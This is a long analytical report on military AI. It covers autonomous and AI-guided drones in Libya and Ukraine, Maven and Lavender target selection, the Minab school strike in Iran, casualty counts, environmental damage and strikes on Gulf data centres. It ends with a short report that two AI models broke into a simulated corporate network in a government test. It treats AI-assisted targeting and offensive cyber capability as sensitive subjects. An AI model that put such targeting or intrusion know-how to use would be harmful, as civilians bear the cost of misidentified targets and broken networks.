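Years earlier, news outlets had announced the first attack by an autonomous weapon. In 2021 a United Nations panel of experts on Libya reported on fighting in 2020, when forces allied with the government in Tripoli pursued the retreating troops of the commander Khalifa Haftar. The panel wrote that drones and autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter that carries explosives, had "hunted down" the troops. It said the weapons were programmed to attack without a data link to an operator, a capability it called "fire, forget and find".

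The panel did not say that a Kargu-2 had killed anyone, although many headlines reported that a robot had killed people on its own initiative. Nor did the panel publish any software, flight record or operator testimony to show which mode the drones were in. The chief executive of STM, the manufacturer, later said that the drone could not select and attack a target unless an operator pressed a button. STM had an obvious interest in saying so, but the panel had offered little evidence to contradict it.

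The panel had good evidence that the Kargu-2 was in Libya, but to show that one had acted autonomously, it also needed evidence of how someone had set up that drone for that attack. The Ukrainian investigators came closer in August because they had the computer and could read its code.

### Measures, countermeasures and interceptors

Each improvement in drones has led the other side to change its defences. Kostiuk and colleagues divide the years from 2022 to 2025 into eight phases. The table condenses them and continues into 2026.

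| Period | Change in drones | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Commercial quadcopters spot vehicles 8 to 10 km away | Large jammers on trucks |
| 2023 | FPV drones strike targets directly | Jammers weighing 1 to 30 kg that soldiers can carry |
| 2024 | Fibre-optic cable replaces the radio link | Physical barriers, guns and other ways to stop the drone itself |
| 2025–2026 | Software completes the attack without a link | Decoys and interceptor drones |

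Russian jamming cut the accuracy of Excalibur, an expensive American guided artillery shell, from 70% to 6% during Ukraine's 2023 offensive, according to Kostiuk and colleagues. But to stop a drone that steers by camera, an army has to deceive the camera or destroy the drone. Bondar reports that recognition software can spot some decoys that fool people, but also lists decoys among the software's most pressing problems. Engineers keep retraining the software on new footage as the enemy changes its disguises.

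Defenders can update their software quickly too. Ukraine's Zvook network uses microphones and a neural network to recognise approaching drones and missiles by their sound. When a new type appears, Zvook's developers need about a week to collect enough recordings of it, and can then update every station remotely.

Interceptor drones, which ram other drones or explode beside them, are a cheaper defence than missiles. They normally chase the target and hit it from behind, but jet-powered drones can outrun them. For example, an interceptor flying at 300 kilometres per hour cannot catch a jet drone flying at 500, so it has to meet the drone from the front. The two then close at 222 metres per second and cover the last kilometre in 4.5 seconds. If the video reaches the pilot half a second late, they are already 111 metres closer than they appear. Guiding the interceptor with an onboard computer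 avoids the radio delay.

On 8 December 2026, Laichter (2026), in *AI-guided drone takes down Geran-5 head-on, Ukraine says*, reported Ukraine's claim that an AI-guided interceptor had brought down a Geran-5 head-on. One success, announced by the side that achieved it, shows that the method can work but not how often it fails. Ukraine has a strong reason to develop the method, since all the missiles effective against these drones are imported, according to Beskrestnov, whom Stanovych (2026) quotes in *Russian drones knocked off target over Kyiv now strike wherever they happen*.

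Autonomy is also easier to justify against drones than against ground targets, because drones have no crew. The software would still have to recognise crewed aircraft, which the Patriot batteries failed to do in 2003.

The Ukrainian analyst Ivan Luzghin, whom Kryzhanivska cites, argues that Russia is using Kyiv as a test range. By his count, Russia sent 60 to 65 jet-powered drones at the city in daylight over 48 hours, and its engineers could use videos posted by residents to see what the drones hit. Daylight helps camera-guided drones, but daytime attacks also disrupt the working day, so the timing alone does not prove that the attacks were tests.

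### How data and designs spread

Ukraine's defence ministry has labelled a large collection of battlefield images and lets approved companies train models on selected parts of it inside a protected system. Swarmer has trained its software on data from more than 82,000 combat missions. Such data is hard to collect in peacetime, which gives foreign companies a reason to work in Ukraine. After Russian jamming defeated the American company Skydio's older drones, its staff visited more than 30 times between 2022 and 2024 and used what they learned to develop a new drone.

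Drone designs move between Ukraine and the United States in both directions. The Hornet's maker, Perennial Autonomy, is an American company founded by Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. In July 2026, while Ukraine was using Hornets in large numbers, operators launched one at a demonstration during a US Marine Corps exercise in California.

Both sides learn from the wreckage of each other's drones. Bondar reports that either side can copy a drone's hardware within weeks, but that encryption makes the software much harder to copy. The VGI-9 also requires a PIN before each mission, so no one can use a captured drone's targeting system without the code. Kostiuk and colleagues warn that Russia and China are collecting battlefield data to train their own models, and that NATO could fall behind.

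Governments would struggle to stop this spread by restricting parts, because some of these drones use free autopilot software and computers that anyone can buy for about $100. Trained models and the combat footage used to train them are easier to protect, as long as their owners encrypt the copies they send into battle.

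## Strike records and investigations: target-selection software and civilian deaths

Drones like the Hornet use AI to hit a target, while headquarters staff use it earlier in the kill chain to decide what to attack. The programs the staff use count as decision-support systems because a person approves each target. The United States and Israel have used them in thousands of strikes. Both militaries keep most records of this use secret, so much of the evidence comes from insiders who talk to journalists and from groups that count deaths.

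### Project Maven, from drone video to target lists

In 2017 the US military was collecting more drone video than its analysts could watch. Project Maven began that year to search footage from the Middle East for possible militant hideouts, according to Klare (2026) in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Its neural networks picked out people and vehicles in the video. Google worked on the project until 2018, when it withdrew after protests and the data-analysis company Palantir replaced it.

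Software can correctly detect a vehicle without showing whether its passengers are fighters, which a commander needs to know before attacking. *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars (Shabibi, 2026), describes an attack during the 2019 raid that killed the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria. Maven correctly detected a vehicle near the compound that the American team had missed, and the ground commander called in helicopters. The attack killed two men and blew off the arm of a third, Barakat, who says they were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. The US military rejected Barakat's claim and never released the results of a second review. Maven's role became public only in 2026, in Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*.

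Besides searching video, Palantir's later product, the Maven Smart System, combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other reports into one map, a process called data fusion. For example, an intercepted signal may place a transmitter somewhere within a circle a kilometre wide, and a satellite picture taken an hour later may show a missile launcher inside that circle. The software has to convert both reports to the same coordinates and estimate whether they concern the same unit. If it joins them wrongly, it may attach a real military signal to a neighbouring building. Fusion also gives false reassurance if several of the reports come from one old record, much as the two Patriot batteries in 2003 reinforced each other's mistake.

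Staff can then sort targets by type, rank them by importance and ask which friendly unit is best placed to strike. Klare quotes Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, as saying commanders previously had to consult "eight or nine systems". Now they can go from finding a target to ordering an attack in one program.

In late 2024 the military added Anthropic's language model, Claude. According to Klare, the combined system can produce ranked lists of targets such as radar stations or senior commanders, then review damage reports after a strike and produce a new list within minutes. (The Pentagon has since barred Anthropic in a dispute over permitted uses and recruited other companies, including OpenAI.) Neither Palantir nor the Pentagon appears to have published how the ranking works. This matters because a ranked list may not show how doubtful the intelligence on each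 target is. If a program multiplied a target's military value by the recorded confidence in the intelligence, a valuable site with an old entry that nobody had questioned would rank near the top.

US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, first publicly linked Maven to particular strikes in February 2024, according to Airwars. Those strikes hit more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. In March 2026 the Pentagon made Maven a "program of record", a status meant to secure its long-term funding.

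Officers are supposed to review every target before anyone orders a strike. Klare quotes Nilza Amaral of the London research institute Chatham House, who fears that automation bias could reduce the officers' approval to "a mere formality".

### Lavender and Gospel in Gaza

The most detailed public account of such approvals comes from Yuval Abraham (2024), an Israeli journalist who interviewed six intelligence officers for *'Lavender'*, published by +972 Magazine and Local Call. The officers described two systems that the Israeli military used in Gaza after the Hamas attack of October 2023. Lavender marked people as suspected militants, and Gospel marked buildings.

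Lavender gave almost every resident of Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. Its developers started with data on known militants, and the program looked for people with similar features, such as being in a messaging group with a militant or changing phones and addresses often. Officers set the score above which a person became a target, and they changed this threshold. At its peak, the list of targets held about 37,000 people.

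Abraham's sources said the military approved wide use of the list about two weeks into the war, after staff checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found that about 90% had links to the militant groups. If that level of precision held for the whole list, about 3,700 people on it had no such link. The true number might be higher. One officer said the training data included employees of Gaza's internal security ministry, whom the officer did not consider militants, and the check would have missed such errors if it counted these employees as correct matches.

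Another officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. At that speed, one person could approve all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. The check would catch a woman the software had flagged by mistake, but not a militant's male relative or a man who had inherited a militant's old phone.

The officers said that another program alerted them when a target went home to his family, and that early in the war the military accepted 15 to 20 civilian deaths for one junior militant. Under those rules, a strike could kill a whole family even if Lavender had identified the father correctly. Commanders set the limit on civilian deaths, and they could have set it just as high without AI.

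In a reply published by The Guardian, the Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts must examine each target independently and that officers assess the expected civilian harm of each strike. But in a 2023 public talk, also reported by The Guardian, an Israeli intelligence officer had described a machine-learning tool that starts from known members of a group and ranks other people by their similarity to them. The officer stressed that people made the decisions. The talk makes the denial hard to accept as worded, but it does not confirm the 20-second or 90% figures, which rest on anonymous testimony. No outsider has examined the software or its logs.

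The military has been more open about Gospel. In November 2023 it announced that the system helped it produce targets quickly, and that the aim was for the machine's recommendation to match a person's identification. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, had said that Israel used to find 50 targets a year in Gaza, but that the new system produced 100 a day during the war of May 2021. Kochavi's figures count the targets produced, not how many were correctly identified.

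### The 2026 war against Iran

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran. O'Connor reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) that they struck more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours with Maven's help. By the White House's count, the US military hit more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, including more than 2,000 command posts and 1,500 air-defence targets. Hudson writes in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes.

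These rates do not show how long anyone spent checking a target. Military planners often prepare target files years before a war, and many people can check different files at once. If each check takes half an hour, checking 1,000 targets takes 500 hours, which about 63 people can complete in one eight-hour shift. A command with enough trained people can therefore strike quickly and still check carefully. But the files also have to be up to date, and some were badly out of date.

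### How a school stayed on the target list

One of the first day's missile strikes hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The building had once been part of an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps naval base, and the US target database still classified it as a military facility. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found that an outdoor play area is visible in Google Earth images from as early as 2017.

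The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation, describes how information about changes at the site failed to reach the people choosing targets. In 2019 an American analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool, but the tool was not connected to the official target database, so commanders never saw the note. The database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on people typing in updates. A federal watchdog warned of its long-standing deficiencies in 2020, and its automated replacement is years late. Staff reviewed the building several times, but no one corrected the entry.

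According to a New York Times report that The Decoder cites, the pictures used for the strike were seven years old. They would date from about 2019, two years after the play area appeared on Google Earth, so they may have shown the play area, a sign that this was a school.

Other safeguards should have caught the error. Intelligence officers are expected to check old target data against newer imagery, according to The New York Times (2026), but the Defense Intelligence Agency had long given Iran's navy a low priority. American procedure also includes target vetting, an optional step in which staff check the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. It is unclear whether anyone started it for Minab. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had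 declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 there was hardly anyone to fill the posts.

Cohen's July 2026 CNN report, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, says that senior officers bypassed database warnings that intelligence on possible targets in Iran was severely out of date. Two sources said the officers did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* adds that the alerts were built into the software used to develop targets. At least in this respect, the software worked as a safeguard and people overrode it. If hundreds of old targets carried the same alert, it would have shown officers that the list needed checking, but not which entry was a school.

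Amnesty International found that guided weapons directly struck the school and 12 structures in the neighbouring Revolutionary Guard compound. The missiles were accurate, but somebody had chosen the wrong building, so better guidance would not have prevented the strike on the school.

### Counting the dead

All the main counts put the number of children killed in the strike above 100, but the totals differ. Iranian authorities reported 168 dead. State media later reported 168 children and 14 adults dead, according to CNN, but that count may mistake the total for the number of children. *Amnesty's research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) records another inconsistency. On 3 March the Iranian judiciary's news agency announced that at least 110 schoolchildren had died, but its breakdown of 66 boys and 54 girls adds up to 120. Including the 26 teachers and four parents it also listed,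 the total would be 150.

Michigan Public (2026) reported at least 165 dead in March, and Human Rights Watch (2026) at least 175. Amnesty's investigation counted 156, including more than 120 children. A United Nations fact-finding mission later counted 157, including 123 children. Because those two figures are so close, a total near 156 is more likely than the higher early ones, though the two investigations may have relied on some of the same witnesses and lists. An internet blackout in Iran made the counts harder to check.

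### Whether AI contributed

In March, investigators examined whether AI models or other data software were to blame for the school strike in Iran. Officials initially told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake, which they called human error. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reported the same conclusion from its own sources.

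Later reporting attributed a larger role to the software. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarises an October investigation by Bloomberg. People involved in the Pentagon's internal review told Bloomberg that military records still labelled the school as a Revolutionary Guard site and that Maven included it among the recommended targets for the first day. Some Central Command staff had trusted Maven's recommendations too much, which took minutes instead of hours to assemble. Specialists in preventing civilian harm did not assess the site, and Bloomberg linked their absence to staff cuts.

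Both accounts can be true. The false information was in the database before Maven used it, and people approved the target. But a program that quickly passes on a bad entry in an authoritative-looking ranked list can make people less likely to question it. To determine how much this mattered at Minab, investigators would need to know whether planners would have listed the building anyway. They might well have, since the official database listed it as a military site. It is harder to establish whether someone working through a shorter list by hand would have looked at a recent picture.

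The Minab strike also weakens the argument that a human decision is enough to protect civilians. In *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026), Ukrainian drone makers say they always leave the final strike to an operator to protect civilians. The operator may see a child through the drone's camera and turn away. Officers approving a cruise missile strike from a list have no such view, so their approval protects civilians only if they have current information and time to use it.

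### Official findings and accountability

The Pentagon's investigation is still secret. According to Cohen, the first two stages of the usual damage review established within a week that the United States was responsible. The third stage, in which analysts normally examine all the relevant imagery and intelligence, had not begun by early July. A US official said a separate investigation was meant to replace it. An independent officer submitted findings to Central Command in April, and the official attributed the later delay to failures that went back years and involved several layers of the system. One of Cohen's sources said instead that the Pentagon "was in damage control".

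In July Trump told Fox News, "I don't think there can be a conclusive report." Bloomberg reported in October that senior Pentagon officials planned to hold the findings until after the 3 November midterm elections. The Pentagon still had not released them as of 26 November, according to O'Connor.

The UN fact-finding mission published its own conclusions in September. Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, quotes its finding of reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime. The mission found that the missiles were aimed at the school building and had not strayed from the base next door, but it did not find that the officers knew children were inside. Some headlines said that the United States had attacked the school intentionally, which could be misread as meaning that the officers did know. The mission judged that they acted with "recklessness", which in law means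 consciously taking an unjustified risk, and that the failure to identify the school went "beyond mere negligence".

The report is not legally binding, according to the Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, and the White House and State Department rejected it. The mission also accused Iran's government of crimes against humanity, so it was not simply taking Iran's side.

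Whether "recklessness" is the right word depends on what the approving officers knew. If the only warning was a 2019 note in an unconnected tool, they could not have seen it, and the fault lies largely with an organisation that failed to maintain its databases. CNN's report is more serious for the commanders, because an officer who sees that the intelligence on a target is severely out of date and approves the strike anyway to save time has knowingly taken a risk. The investigation's interviews could settle the question, but Central Command has restricted them to a handful of officers.

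Responsibility is hard to assign, partly because so many people contributed. An analyst wrote a note in the wrong place, managers left databases unconnected, officials cut the civilian-protection staff, and officers passed the target along. Each can blame someone else, or Maven. American doctrine assigns responsibility more clearly to commanders, who decide what to strike and must distinguish civilian from military objects, even when software draws up the list. But holding only the last officer responsible would not fix the database. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) called for accountability and reform within the military, and the organisation wants the United States to publish the findings and discipline or prosecute those responsible.

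Hudson goes further, arguing for a rule that requires a pause, an independent audit and a public accounting after grave civilian harm. A general pause during a war would be hard for any commander to accept, and an enemy could exploit it by staging or provoking civilian deaths. A narrower rule would avoid most of this problem. After Minab, for example, the military could have paused attacks only on fixed sites where its intelligence was more than, say, two years old, until someone had looked at a new picture of each site.

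### Somalia before and after Maven

Investigating a single strike can show how a mistake happened, but not whether mistakes have become more common. Shabibi tried to measure this in Somalia, where American forces have fought the Islamist group al-Shabaab for years. According to Manson's book, Maven arrived at Baledogle airbase in December 2017. The military had already trained Maven's models on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia. Shabibi compared the two years before Maven's arrival with the two years after.

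| | Two years before | Two years after | After, at the earlier rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| US strikes | 64 | 153 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 | 60 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.39 |

The last column shows the estimated number of civilian deaths if strikes had increased but deaths per strike had stayed the same. Of the 54 additional deaths, about 35 correspond to the larger number of strikes and 19 to the higher number of deaths per strike. The Intercept's headline for the investigation, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, is accurate, but about two-thirds of the rise came from more strikes.

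Maven may still have contributed to those 35 deaths if it found targets that analysts would have missed and so led to extra strikes. Another obvious reason for the extra strikes is that in March 2017 President Trump exempted much of Somalia from rules that had required near-certainty that a strike would kill no civilians. Under the looser rules, commanders could attack more often and accept more risk to bystanders, so both strikes and deaths per strike could have risen without any AI. The "before" period also includes about nine months under the looser rules, so it does not reflect the old rules alone. Maven itself could have increased civilian deaths, reduced them or had no effect.

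The numbers are also small. One strike on a crowded house can kill ten people, so two or three such strikes could explain the whole increase in deaths per strike. The counts depend on local reports. The Intercept (2020) reported an earlier Airwars estimate that US actions had killed at least 71 to 139 civilians in Somalia since 2007, while the US military's Africa Command admitted to only two civilian casualties. The two periods in Shabibi's comparison alone include at least 104 deaths. Airwars has evidently either learnt of more deaths or changed how it counts them, and better reporting in later years could make the later strikes look deadlier.

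Shabibi's more cautious conclusion, that there is no evidence Maven reduced harm, is well supported. Recorded deaths per strike in Somalia rose by about a third, and anyone who says the software made strikes there more precise would have to explain that increase. Looser rules might be the cause, but the Pentagon has not published the data that would show it.

### Greater precision and a larger number of strikes

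The strongest case for AI targeting is that it could catch the kind of mistake people already make, such as the one that killed the children in Minab. A program could compare every proposed target with public maps, school registers and recent satellite pictures, and send any discrepancy to an analyst. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that they hoped for such checks. A computer can run them on 13,000 targets without fatigue, and it could have found the playground in Minab without special intelligence, because the playground was visible on Google Earth.

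Few armed forces seem to have bought AI for this purpose. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for such features and so don't get them. He also said that civilian deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody checked, and that AI which merely copies existing tasks "can speed up that type of error".

The disagreement over precision and speed arises partly because total civilian deaths depend on both the number of strikes and the average deaths per strike. If software cuts deaths per strike by a third but allows three times as many strikes, total deaths double. Advocates who call each strike safer and critics who say the software led to more deaths can then both be right. Semafor raises the same possibility for automation in general.

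Advocates also argue that extra strikes may shorten a war and save lives overall. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that AI helped American leaders decide faster than Iran could react. The Iran war is poor evidence for this argument so far. By July, Cooper had told Washington that the military had mostly exhausted its target list, according to an Axios report that O'Connor cites. But Iran was still attacking American forces in late November. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". A larger campaign might still have prevented some Iranian attacks, and nobody can know how the war would have gone without Maven.

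### What the Pentagon could disclose

In *Questions for Congress*, Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn (2026) call on legislators to ask the Pentagon how it uses AI for targeting and what protections civilians have. For Minab, the most useful answers would be in the logs, which should show when the school was added to the strike list, whether Maven or a person added it, what warnings appeared on the screen, who dismissed them and how long the reviewers spent on the target.

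To judge the software in general, analysts would need similar data on many strikes, including those that went well. For each strike, they would need to know whether Maven had proposed the target, how old the intelligence was, whether staff had vetted it and how many civilians died. They could then compare strikes with and without the software on similar targets under the same rules, which was impossible in Somalia. They would also need the recommendations that officers rejected, because an officer who approved all 1,000 proposed targets may have had an excellent list or may not have been checking it.

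The Pentagon could also order an audit without waiting for years of data. Independent analysts could randomly select 400 of the 13,000 targets in Iran and check each against imagery from just before the attack. If they found that 8 were not military sites, the best estimate for the whole campaign would be about 260 wrong targets, with a likely range of roughly 110 to 510. Finding none would be evidence for the advocates, though the campaign could still have included up to about 100 wrong targets.

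Officials can reasonably object that target files reveal how the United States gathers intelligence. But they could publish totals and show the details only to cleared inspectors and members of Congress.

US Africa Command had acknowledged 106 strikes in Somalia in 2026 by 3 December, according to *US Announces Two More Airstrikes in Somalia* (DeCamp, 2026). That is more than two-thirds of the number in the two years after Maven arrived. The command stopped publishing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025.

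## Damage assessments: the environment and shared infrastructure

Researchers have measured some of the environmental damage from recent wars quite well, because other countries' satellites can detect a burning fuel depot even when an armed force keeps its casualty estimates secret. Explosives and fire cause most of that damage, so the main difficulty is estimating how much would have happened without AI.

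### The Tehran oil fires

On 7 March 2026 Israeli aircraft bombed four oil sites in and around Tehran. Live Science's *A single day of attacks on Iranian oil refineries* describes a study that tracked the resulting cloud with Chinese and European satellites. Sulphur dioxide absorbs particular wavelengths of light, so the researchers estimated the amount in the air from how much of that light was missing when it reached the instruments. They calculated that the fires had released 29,800 tonnes of the gas by the next day. The cloud affected about 300,000 square kilometres and travelled 2,000 kilometres before mostly dispersing by the end of 9 March.

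That total may be too high. Sulphur makes up half the weight of sulphur dioxide, so the burning oil would have contained about 14,900 tonnes of sulphur. In Human Rights Watch's *Israel’s oil depot strikes endanger environment, health* (2026), a former engineer at Tehran's refining company says the depots stored only petrol and diesel. Even if those fuels were 1% sulphur, far above modern limits for road fuel, about 1.5 million tonnes would have had to burn in roughly a day. The estimate is more plausible if heavier oil also burned, which is possible because the satellite study lists the Tehran refinery as one of the four sites, whereas Human Rights Watch lists a depot next to it.

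There is less evidence from the ground. Residents told Human Rights Watch about black rain and coughing, and one woman said her sister's lungs still hurt more than a week later. But a World Health Organization spokesman had seen no official measurements of pollutants in the air people were breathing. The experts who warned of lung disease, cancer and decades of groundwater pollution said their health warnings were projections and that they needed more data. UNEP's *Statement on environmental damage arising from the conflict in the Middle East* (2026) confirmed the strikes by remote sensing and likewise described the long-term effects as a concern.

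None of these assessments links AI to the attack. According to *Operation Epic Fury*, by the British non-profit Conflict and Environment Observatory (CEOBS), Israel had decided to attack around 30 oil sites across Iran. Israel defended the Tehran strikes by saying that the depots supplied Iran's armed forces. Human Rights Watch confirmed that civilians used the depots but could not determine whether the military did too. One of them, Shahran, dates from the 1970s and supplied fuel stations across the capital, so it could be found without software. AI may have helped to schedule the air campaign, but the people who put oil depots on the target list are responsible for these fires.

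### How complete the damage counts are

CEOBS had identified more than 300 incidents of possible environmental harm by the time the United States claimed to have hit 5,000 sites. Its director told DW that this was "just the tip of the iceberg". The group finds most incidents through social media, so it is more likely to record burning oil tanks, which people film from rooftops, than a slow chemical leak inside a factory. CEOBS's *Iran War* (2026) warns that the incidents need fuller verification. Iran's internet blackout and delays in the release of satellite images hid other incidents. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), Gulf monarchies also censored footage of damage.

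Carbon dioxide totals depend on even more assumptions, because researchers have to estimate how much fuel and material burned. Live Science cites an analysis that found the war had caused more emissions by 14 March than Iceland produced in all of 2024. Iran's environment department attributed nearly a million tonnes to attacks on industrial and protected sites in ten provinces, according to Iran Daily's *Nearly 1m tons of CO2 released during war*. As a party to the war, Iran has an interest in reporting a high figure.

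A CEOBS study published on ReliefWeb found heavy metals and hydrocarbons in soil and water samples from southern Ukraine. Some were above safe concentrations, but the study did not identify them as an immediate risk to people. It also suggested that the 2023 breach of the Kakhovka dam had spread older pollution, including oil spills, over a wider area. Soil tests cannot determine whether the munitions that left metals behind used AI.

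### Cable, batteries and wrecked drones

Fibre-optic drones leave kilometres of cable on every flight. UWEC Work Group's *Fiber-optic drone pollution in Ukraine* (2026) reports that the cable consists mainly of a plastic called PMMA, which breaks down into tiny particles over time. Studies suggest that such particles can reduce crop yields and disturb soil microbes, but research on the cable itself has barely begun. UWEC also describes cases involving birds and other animals. Some experts think the drones' lithium batteries are the greater threat.

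A PMMA cable 15 kilometres long and a quarter of a millimetre thick weighs about 0.9 kilograms, so 10,000 flights would leave about 9 tonnes of plastic. That is a small weight for a long front line, but it amounts to 150,000 kilometres of cable, which could be a bigger problem for nesting birds or farm machinery than the weight suggests.

The cable protects drones from jamming, as Moreland notes for CEOBS, and its use is not a result of AI. If more drones had onboard guidance, fewer would need a cable, though they would still have batteries.

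### What AI guidance adds

AI guidance could increase pollution by making attacks on fuel and industry cheaper or more frequent. According to Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare*, Ukraine's defence ministry reports a sharp rise in strikes on depots, transport routes and other targets behind the front, and links it partly to AI guidance. But Ukraine was also expanding these operations, which now reach up to 200 kilometres behind the front, so AI guidance may account for only part of the rise.

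Success rates that Ukrainian officials and manufacturers gave CSIS allow a rough estimate of how guidance changes the environmental damage from drone attacks. To burn 100 fuel tanks, an army needs about 670 drones at a 15% success rate without guidance, or about 130 at a 75% rate with it. If the army stops at 100 tanks, the fires produce the same amount of smoke either way, but guidance leaves about 540 fewer wrecked drones and their batteries on the ground. If it sends 670 guided drones, it burns about 500 tanks.

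In the second case AI could be responsible for up to 400 of the 500 fires. The true share would be smaller if the army could have sent extra unguided drones or missiles instead, or if the software helped less than the officials said. The officials' estimates did not come from attacks on fuel tanks. So the effect of AI guidance on pollution remains conjecture. To measure it, an independent team would need records of comparable attacks with and without the software, plus satellite data on the fires.

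### Energy use of military computing

No government appears to have published how much electricity its military AI uses. DW reports an estimate that armed forces cause about 5.5% of global greenhouse gas emissions, and notes that governments have no duty to report their military emissions. The estimate covers all military activity, so it can't be used to work out how much comes from computers.

The computers on drones use very little electricity. One that draws 60 watts, which is high for the small boards in these aircraft, uses 0.12 kilowatt-hours in a two-hour flight. Ten thousand such flights would use 1,200 kilowatt-hours, about as much as an American home uses in six weeks. Training the models and running systems such as Maven in data centres probably takes far more, but the figures needed to calculate how much are not public.

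Total electricity use by data centres is not a measure of military use, because most of their work is civilian. Local pollution measurements have the same limitation. *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center* (2026) used two satellites to measure nitrogen dioxide, a gas that irritates the lungs, around one site. Between April and July 2026, the increase near the turbines equalled about 49% of the area's earlier average, and the increase in August and September was 2.4 times as large. The typical change at 655 comparison sites was close to zero, so weather or a satellite error is an unlikely explanation. This is strong evidence that powering AI can pollute the air, but the study does not present the site as military. Satellites could detect turbines at a military data centre in the same way, but if an army shared the building with other customers, they could not separate its share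 of the pollution.

### Power grids and satellite navigation

Russia has attacked Ukraine's power grid with missiles and drones since October 2022. Ukrainian officials said the country lost about 9 gigawatts of generating capacity in the spring of 2024 alone, roughly half of its peak demand the previous winter. Most of the drones in those attacks flew to coordinates that crews had loaded before launch, which can work without target recognition because power stations do not move.

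AI could make Russian drone attacks on Ukraine's power grid more damaging. Image matching would keep a drone on course when Ukraine jams satellite navigation, and terminal guidance could steer it into a transformer instead of the yard around it. Large transformers often take more than a year to replace. Russia's newer drones can at least navigate by image matching, but there does not seem to be a public count of grid strikes that depended on it.

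Jamming satellite navigation harms civilians because airlines and ships use the same satellites as armies. The signals are so weak at ground level that a modest transmitter can drown them out. A more sophisticated one can imitate them and give receivers a false position, which is called spoofing. In April 2024 Finnair suspended flights to Tartu in Estonia for a month after interference forced two of its aircraft to turn back. Estonia blamed Russia for the interference. The flights resumed once the airport had an approach procedure that worked without satellites.

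The effect on shipping is harder to establish. During the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, interference near the Strait of Hormuz made many ships appear to be in the wrong place, and two tankers collided. The United Arab Emirates attributed the collision to a navigational misjudgement, so it is unclear whether jamming contributed.

AI contributes at most indirectly to the jamming of satellite signals. Armies jam these signals mainly to stop drones and guided bombs, most of which would exist without machine learning. If cameras replace satellite navigation on most drones, jamming will protect armies less, and they might do less of it. Until then, they have reason to keep jamming because many weapons still depend on satellites.

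### The data centre attacks in the Gulf

On 1 March 2026, the day after the war against Iran began, drones damaged data centres belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing power to companies and governments. Amazon said that two sites in the United Arab Emirates "were directly struck" and that a nearby strike damaged a third, in Bahrain (The National, *Drone strikes damage Amazon data centres in UAE and Bahrain, disrupting services*, 2026). The company expected a prolonged recovery (Bloomberg, *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain*, 2026). Drone activity disrupted the Bahrain site again later that month. Reuters called the strike in the Emirates the first known military disruption of a major American technology company's data centre (cited in Nation Thailand, *AWS Bahrain data centre disrupted amid war-linked drone activity*).

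Amazon's notices show how the damage spread from one service to another. According to 404 Media's *Amazon data centers on fire after Iranian missile strikes on Dubai*, the impact at one site started a fire, and while firefighters put it out, they shut off both the mains supply and the generators that normally keep servers running through a power cut. When the servers stopped, so did services that ran on them. Kahn (2026), in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, reports outages in banking and payments, far from any explosion.

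Cloud companies guard against such failures by dividing a region into separate zones, so that a customer can keep a copy of its system in a second building. Suppose each of two zones is out on 1% of days. If the causes are unrelated, both will be out on one day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years. But a single wave of drones can hit both on the same day, which makes a joint outage more likely than this calculation suggests. Customers in the Emirates reported outages in two zones at once.

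Power and communications failures can also prolong each other, because mobile phone masts need electricity and engineers need working communications to coordinate restarting a power grid. Meanwhile, people without a payment system struggle to buy fuel for generators. In the Gulf, a fire led to a documented loss of power, which then disrupted computing and finance. This is not evidence that a whole region's grid would collapse in the same way.

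The US military's use of AI may have given Iran a reason to attack. *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* says that the US military runs the unclassified version of Claude on AWS, but that the military did not disclose whether the strikes affected its operations. The reports do not show that AI guided the drones. When an army rents space in the same cloud as banks and food-delivery companies, its enemy can argue that the data centers are military targets.

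### Break-ins by AI models

An attacker can also disable a network without touching the building. The AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced models, reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two OpenAI models had broken into Zero Energy, the hardest simulated company network it had built. The network took five months to design, build and secure, and unlike the institute's earlier networks, it had no planted way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results.

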